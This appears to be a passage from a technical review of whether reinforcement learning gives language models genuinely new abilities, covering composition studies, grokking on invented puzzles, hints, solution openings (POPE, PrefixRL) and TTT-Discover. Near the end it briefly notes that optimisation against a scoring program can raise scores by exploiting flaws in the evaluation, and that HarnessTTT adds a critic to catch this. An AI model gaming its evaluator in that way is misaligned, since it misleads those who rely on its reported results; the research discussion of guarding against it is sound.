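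In other studies too, practice on combined problems has helped more than practice on their parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69%, compared with 40% for one trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. These models were pretrained on web data and may already have learned some composition there, so the gains show that the training method is useful but not that it taught the models a new ability.

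Difficulty depends on how the parts fit together as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each solution to the Countdown number game as a tree, with one branch for each side of an operation. Models trained by reinforcement learning could handle more numbers and new tree shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on trees with a complicated right-hand side, such as a − (b × (c + d)). This suggests that training did not teach one general rule for combining operations, because such a rule should work equally well on either side.

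### Programs in a language nobody had written before

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for abilities that a model did not show even in many attempts. Their collection of programming tasks, DELTA, includes puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a computer game from 2010. A robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the program has to accept or reject the tape. One kind of instruction removes the first colour from the tape and chooses the robot's route according to that colour. Another adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented the puzzles and the text version of the language, so neither could have been in any model's pretraining data.

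In a family of puzzles called HAS, the program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress, as expected when every attempt in a group fails. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

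Sun and colleagues combined the two rewards by switching to the pass/fail reward after a warm-up with partial credit. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed all tests. Then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. They call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress, and take it as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover strategies.

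The suddenness by itself is weak evidence of discovery, since the two-outcome model shows the same pattern when training only makes an existing outcome more likely. The starting success rate of zero is better evidence, but a measured rate of zero can miss a small chance of success. If 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles all fail, the average success probability is below about 1 in 4,300, at 95% confidence. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce no successes in 12,800 attempts 28% of the time.

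The model may also have been more familiar with the method than with the language. To find a pattern in a tape, a program has to keep track of how much of the pattern it has matched, which is a textbook technique in computer science. In another experiment that supports this, Sun and colleagues replaced the warm-up with practice on easier puzzles. Practice that included another kind of pattern matching led to near-complete success on HAS, while practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. Partial credit did not always help. On a harder family called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose a little, but no program passed them all.

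A second set of tasks tested how far a learned skill extends. The model had to write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside a polygon and gives their exact position at a chosen time. Sun and colleagues trained it on 6,000 basic problems of six types, such as rotating containers, gravity and several balls. After about 200 steps with little reward, it suddenly reached about 70% on the training problems. They then tried three kinds of change:

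| Kind of test | Example | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | smaller containers, with more frequent collisions | 50–75% on easy variants, 15–50% on medium ones, below 10% on hard ones |
| Compositional | a moving container together with gravity | 60–70%, from near zero before training |
| Transformative | special starting positions that make the ball repeat its path exactly | near zero |

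The compositional result contrasts with an earlier test in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed problems that needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can put the code for gravity next to the code for a moving container, whereas a mathematics problem may require a new idea to connect the skills. In both studies, models still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

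Writing a program that simulates bouncing balls is also a popular informal test of language models, so the starting model's training data may well have included such programs. The second set of tasks is therefore better evidence about how skills spread than about whether those skills were new.

### Arithmetic stories with a known history

To control all of the training, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem is a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, in which some quantities depend on others. Its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires. An answer counts as correct only if every intermediate quantity is also right, which practically rules out lucky guesses.

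Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On problems within the pretraining range, GRPO raised pass@1 in every case but never raised pass@128. On problems beyond that range, training on 11–14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. The improvement extended to problems with 15–20 operations, which neither stage of training had included. Training on problems that pretraining had already covered, or on problems far too hard for the model, brought no such gain.

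Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the edge of competence, where a model usually fails but succeeds at least once in many attempts. They argue that this reconciles the two sides, because Yue and colleagues found no gain at large k on mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well, while other studies found gains on invented tasks that went beyond pretraining.

The explanation fits only part of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues' pretrained model already solved nearly all problems with 2–10 operations within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise. Yue and colleagues' base model solved only 69% of the Omni-MATH test within 256 attempts, so pass@256 had plenty of room to rise, but GRPO didn't raise it. Perhaps the remaining problems were too hard to be at the edge of the model's competence, but nobody can check that without knowing the model's training data.

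Problems with 15 to 20 operations were harder for the pretrained model than their extra steps alone would explain. Suppose a model solves 3% of ten-operation problems on the first attempt, which is enough to solve 98% of them within 128 attempts. If longer problems only added steps of the same reliability, the model would solve about half of the 15-operation problems and 11% of the 20-operation ones within 128 attempts. The pretrained model's actual results in that range were near zero. Reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems helped to remove the extra difficulty. It could have done so through a single general improvement, such as keeping track of more quantities, that works for problems of many lengths.

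A second experiment varied how much the model saw of a new story setting during pretraining. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in a familiar setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems in the new one. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the new setting. On the harder problems, many of its correct solutions had a structure unlike those in the familiar setting, so it was doing more than copying old solutions with new words.

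Even 0.1% of 10 billion tokens is about 10 million tokens. These percentages come from one very small model on one kind of problem, so the threshold between 0.1% and 1% is unlikely to hold for larger models.

Zhang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with mid-training at equal compute, using problems from the same range of 11–14 operations. On new problems in that range, mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning did better than reinforcement learning alone. On problems with 15–20 operations, a modest amount of mid-training followed by much more reinforcement learning did best. Next-token prediction can therefore also extend the range of problems a model can solve, but in this experiment reinforcement learning helped more on problems with more operations than the training examples.

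### What must be there before training

In all four studies, the model already knew the basic operations: legal moves, single functions, ordinary programming or simple arithmetic. It is less clear whether the model must also have seen them combined. *Select and Improve* found that it must, and Zhang and colleagues' models had combined up to ten operations during pretraining. Yuan and colleagues' model had practised the new functions only one at a time, but it had already learned language and probably code. None of the studies used reinforcement learning alone to teach combining to a model that had no experience of combining anything.

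Successes also had to be fairly common at the start. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model solves at least once in a feasible number of attempts, which was 128 in their tests. In chess, a move counted as rare at any probability below one in 20. DELTA started from a lower success rate, but the run began to improve only with partial credit. Each step after the warm-up used 48 groups of 16 attempts, which adds up to about 21,600 groups over the 450 flat steps. Even a constant success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about 35 successful groups, the number at which half of the runs took off in the key-and-hammer world. That threshold may not apply to a 4-billion-parameter model, but a long flat phase can still contain many rewards.

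### Whether a new combination is a new ability

Yuan and colleagues point out that people also acquire skills by combining old ones. A proof combines known rules of inference, and a program combines known instructions. If combinations never count as new, then no proof or program is new, and the claim that reinforcement learning creates nothing new becomes true by definition.

But counting combinations can exaggerate how much training changed a model. With 21 functions, there are over 4 million possible chains of five. A model that learns to apply each function to the previous result can solve all of them, including millions it has never seen, so training may have strengthened one habit rather than added millions of abilities.

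A useful comparison is between how often the model solves a combined problem and how often it gets each part right. If it applies f and g correctly 90% of the time each but solves g(f(x)) only once in 1,000 attempts, it knows both parts but can't reliably combine them. Raising that rate to 81% (0.9 × 0.9) would matter in practice, even though the model already knew every part. The change would still be reweighting, because one success in 1,000 attempts is an observable rate. Ruling out reweighting takes a much larger sample than these studies used.

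Such a sample takes little compute with small models. For Zhang and colleagues' model, 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens at each of 100 problems would take about 3% of the compute used for pretraining. Researchers could then directly measure the model's success rates before reinforcement learning, down to about one in 10,000, and see whether the model already occasionally solved the problems that reinforcement learning made solvable.

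## Training on problems the base model never solves

GRPO and MaxRL learn nothing from a problem if every attempt at it fails. This happens often in ordinary training data. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, a common training set, within 32 attempts each. Learning from the rest requires information beyond whether each complete attempt is correct. Whether reinforcement learning deserves credit for the result depends on where that information comes from.

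### One step at a time

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.05. It gets all ten right with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, so no laboratory could sample enough attempts to see a success.

If a checker can mark each step, the model gets the first step right about once in 20 tries, which is often enough for training to make it reliable. The same then happens with each later step in turn. Even if each step needed 100 successes, all ten would take at most about 20,000 tries, provided that learning a new step doesn't undo the earlier ones. The missing information comes from the checker. A verdict on one step carries 0.29 bits on average, while a verdict on a complete attempt by the starting model carries about 4 × 10⁻¹² bits.

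Each stage makes common something that the current model does once in 20 tries. After ten stages, the model reliably does something that the first model would never have done in any practical number of attempts. A run can therefore create new behaviour even though each stage only reweights what the current model already does.

The best-known case is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It began with a randomly initialised network and the rules of each game, but no human games. It trained by playing against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Against a strong chess engine, it would have lost practically every game and learned almost nothing. Before each move, a search used the network's evaluations to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training the network to favour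 those moves made later searches stronger. AlphaZero eventually beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

Reinforcement learning clearly created this skill, since the starting network played at random. People supplied the rules and a perfect simulator, but no examples of good play.

Language tasks often lack such steps. A theorem has no easier version that gets harder as the model improves. The proof language Lean can check whether a lemma is true, but not whether it will help prove the theorem. Partial credit can also fail to lead to a full solution, as it did in the PREPEND puzzles.

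### Hints

A hint can supply the decisive step. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025), Nath, Lau and colleagues at Scale AI first measured how much ordinary GRPO achieves without hints. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on over 500,000 problems in mathematics, science and code. They then looked at test problems that a model failed in one attempt before training and solved in one attempt afterwards.

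If the starting model could solve such a problem within 16 attempts, they counted the problem as self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own occasional successes and turns pass@16 into pass@1. If all 16 attempts failed, they counted it as a capability gain. Both occurred at every model size, but self-distillation always accounted for most of the progress.

Sixteen failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since they are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%. Nath and colleagues call a gain judged by this standard an effective capability gain, because training also used 16 attempts per problem. They also define an absolute gain, which is measured by raising k, the number of attempts, until one more attempt improves pass@k by less than some small percentage.

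That stricter definition can also stop too early. In the earlier example where half the problems have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001, the 51st attempt improves pass@k by only 0.14%. Nearly half the problems are still unsolved at that point, and 10,000 attempts would solve almost all of them.

Nath and colleagues developed Guide to increase capability gains. When every attempt at a training problem fails, the model tries again with hints in the prompt. GPT-4o writes these hints from a human solution, describing useful principles and approaches but leaving out the calculations. Guide then trains the model to produce the successful solutions from the problem alone. It weights each token by the ratio of its probability without the hints to its probability with them, and adjusts the weights so that tokens the model would rarely write without hints still affect training.

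The benefit lasted when the hints were gone. Averaged over seven mathematics tests without hints, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows:

| Training | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| Imitating human solutions | 40.4% | 53.8% |
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| Guide | 51.0% | 70.2% |
| Guide, with hints on every problem | 41.0% | 60.0% |

Giving hints on every problem removed most of the benefit, presumably because the model came to depend on them. Guide beats GRPO by only 2 to 3 points, and the averages mix problems the starting model often solved with ones it never did, so they don't show how many problems went from never being solved to being solved reliably.

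In the same paper's theory, the extra gain from hints is proportional to the model's success probability without them, so hints should help least with solutions that the model would almost never write unaided. If a model takes the right approach once in 1,000 attempts, a hint that names the approach supplies about ten bits of information. Guide's advantage over GRPO therefore comes from information that people and GPT-4o supplied, although reinforcement learning taught the model to use it on its own.

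### Starting partway through a solution

A correct solution can supply the missing stages. If the model in the ten-step example is given the first nine correct steps, it finishes the solution once in 20 tries. After it learns the last step, it can start from eight steps, and so on back to the beginning. The multi-turn version of SpannerSampling also works backwards in this way.

The method in *POPE* needs only one starting point per problem. Qu and colleagues took human solutions to 256 hard mathematics problems and looked for the shortest opening of each solution that let Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 finish correctly at least once. They then trained the model with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. The model learned only to continue from the openings, not to imitate them.

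The problems chosen were ones that the base model had failed in all of 128 attempts. In a later test, the base model solved 0.57% of them with one attempt and 7.4% with sixteen. Luck can explain the difference, since a model with a 0.57% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 128 times in a row 48% of the time. A search through a large collection for problems with no successes will therefore pick up many that the model can occasionally solve.

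The following scores are for problems without any opening supplied. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, whose problems were not part of the training.

| Training | Hard problems, k = 1 | Hard problems, k = 16 | HMMT 2025, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| GRPO on the hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

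The model kept the ability after training, but ordinary GRPO alone produced about 25 of the 35 points that POPE gained at k = 16, and the human openings account for roughly the other 10. GRPO could find successes to reward without those openings because the starting model could solve these problems, though very rarely. The model was also trained on these same problems, so it may have learned some of the answers. The improvement on HMMT is better evidence of a general skill.

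The model often restated the supplied opening in its own words, which seems to have helped it reach the same ideas later without the opening. In another experiment, Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat or refer to the opening, and it solved more problems when given an opening but fewer without one.

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model's own solutions instead of human ones. They chose 1,000 problems that a Llama-3.1-8B model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, then kept sampling until it had solved every one. From each solution they took three openings, each 40% to 80% of the solution's length, and trained the model on problems with and without them. They call this method PrefixRL.

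On the original training problems, with no opening supplied, PrefixRL was over 45 percentage points more accurate than the strongest alternative, which imitated the same solutions before using reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the advantage was about 30 points. PrefixRL also reached the same accuracy with about half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's lead grew from 18 points at k = 8 to 28 points at k = 64, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found for ordinary RLVR.

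Training only on problems with openings also improved results on the same problems without them. This worked even when the model saw only very long openings, although training then took many more steps. The model could also move away from the approach it was given. On one problem, over half of the training prompts mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model at first used it in about 90% of its answers. During training, the model used that theorem less and less and turned to an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had at first appeared in under 2% of its answers.

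A related problem in the prompt can have a similar effect. Setlur and colleagues took two hard problems that shared a general strategy and trained the model on the first, with the second and its solution in the prompt. With four attempts, the model then solved the first problem 63% of the time and the second 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the first problem alone reached only 18%. An unrelated problem in the prompt gave no such benefit.

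PrefixRL is the best evidence so far that a language model can make very rare successes common without solutions from people or another model. The information came from a verifier and a large number of samples. But the model had solved every problem at least once before training, so the behaviour is new only when compared with what the model produced in 512 attempts. Compared with the larger set of samples that contained the solutions, training made existing behaviour more common. Some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses, since the verifier checked only answers. The Llama model had also learned to reason by distillation from stronger models, so its own solutions depended partly on them. Openings written by Qwen3-4B worked about as well for Llama as its own, but then another model was supplying the solutions directly.

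### Easier problems and more exploration

Easier problems can help a model learn to solve a hard problem in stages, without revealing any part of the hard solution. They work best when they teach the skill the model lacks, as they did for the HAS puzzles and the longer arithmetic stories. Whoever chooses the easier problems, or writes the program that generates them, supplies information about what the model needs to learn.

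Adding easy problems chosen without regard to the missing skill can reduce accuracy on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easy problems to their 256 hard ones. After training with ordinary GRPO, accuracy on the hard problems was 2.2%, compared with 13.6% when the model trained on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards, at the expense of the others. In a two-problem test, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem interfered less. Supplying openings for the hard problems largely prevented the damage, keeping accuracy at 14.0%.

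Exploration bonuses are meant to produce a first success by making the model less predictable. The common entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, but doesn't indicate which unusual tokens are useful. In tests by Qu and colleagues, it made the model's output increasingly random without increasing the number of hard problems the model could solve. Loosening GRPO's clipping rule so that rare successes could have a larger effect didn't help either. Extra randomness can add mistakes faster than it adds good ideas, as with raising the temperature in the 41-choice example.

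Rewarding pass@k directly has a different weakness. The gradient of pass@k on one problem is

∇[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

When p is close to zero, this is about k times the ordinary gradient ∇p. The problem gets more weight than easier ones, but a run still has nothing to learn from until some attempt succeeds. Qu and colleagues found that larger values of k made results on the hard problems worse. They suggest that the method, which is meant to encourage variety, also gives some credit to wrong attempts and so weakens the contrast with rare correct ones.

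### Training on a single open problem

Some problems have a score that can keep improving, such as the running time of a program. Even if no attempt beats the best known solution, the score shows which attempts come closer. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on one problem at a time. They call the method TTT-Discover (TTT stands for test-time training).

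The method stores earlier solutions in an archive and asks the model to improve on them. It chooses which to improve with a rule adapted from the kind of search AlphaZero used, favouring solutions that have led to a very good result or that the model has rarely tried to improve. Fifty successive 3% reductions in running time cut it by 78%, so the model can achieve a large improvement without making one in a single attempt.

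TTT-Discover also changes the training objective. It needs one excellent solution, so average quality matters little. For each starting solution, it maximises

ln E[e^(βR)]

where R is the score and β controls how strongly the objective favours the best attempts. If one attempt scores 1.00 and another 1.05, ordinary reinforcement learning values them almost equally. With β = 50, the better one gets about 12 times as much weight. The method adjusts β during training, because a large value early on makes training unstable.

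A run had 50 training steps with 512 attempts each and cost about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared it with 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model, which is the same total number. These are some of their results:

| Problem | Earlier record | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
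| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an A100 chip, in microseconds | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, in microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

The Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a number in one and a number in the other occurs too often. The inequalities come from a related part of mathematics, and TriMul is a calculation used to predict protein structures. TTT-Discover also set records in a programming contest and on a biological data problem, but it only matched the best known packings of circles in a square, and it did not beat the best human entry on a second kind of GPU program.

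Each mathematical result is an explicit function from which anyone can compute the bound, and the mathematician Davide Torlo, who reviewed the results, confirmed that this check is straightforward. The organisers of the GPU competition found that the TriMul program used much the same strategy as the best human entry but carried it out better. They also warned that the program's use of lower-precision numbers could cause errors in larger applications.

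In this setting, an initial success rate of zero means that none of the 25,600 independent attempts reached the final result. For TriMul, the best program from these attempts took over four times as long to run as TTT-Discover's program on both chips. The untrained model's chance of matching TTT-Discover's program in one attempt is therefore below about 1 in 8,500, at 95% confidence. On the Erdős problem, however, the untrained model had already beaten the old record.

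But the comparison changes two things at once, because TTT-Discover trains the model and also lets it build on earlier solutions. OpenEvolve, which builds on earlier solutions without training, did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematical problems in the table. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that OpenEvolve's long prompts often left the model too little room to finish an answer.

Later work makes it doubtful that training was essential. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) left the model's weights unchanged and improved an external memory instead. On all three tasks tested within the TTT-Discover framework, this scored higher than training did, using two models. With Qwen3-8B, it also needed over 80% less computation. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model, which suggests changes, while a stronger,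 unchanged model writes the solutions.

TTT-Discover created solutions better than any known before. The information behind them came from the scoring program, the archive and the model's existing knowledge. On the first autocorrelation inequality, for example, the model made much of its progress with linear programming, following ideas from earlier human work on the problem. Showing that the weight changes were responsible for the discoveries would require a comparison with a model whose weights stay fixed but which has an equally good memory.

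This approach also relies on the scoring program more than RLVR with a simple answer check does, because thousands of attempts push towards whatever the program rewards. *HarnessTTT* (2026), which improves the software around an unchanged model, warns that a higher score may come from exploiting a flaw in the evaluation, and adds a separate critic to look for such exploits.

Anyone can run the TriMul program or check the bounds without the model. Finding out whether the model keeps a useful ability would require testing the trained weights on other problems. TTT-Discover does not aim to produce such an ability, because it trains each model to solve one problem and does not use it afterward.
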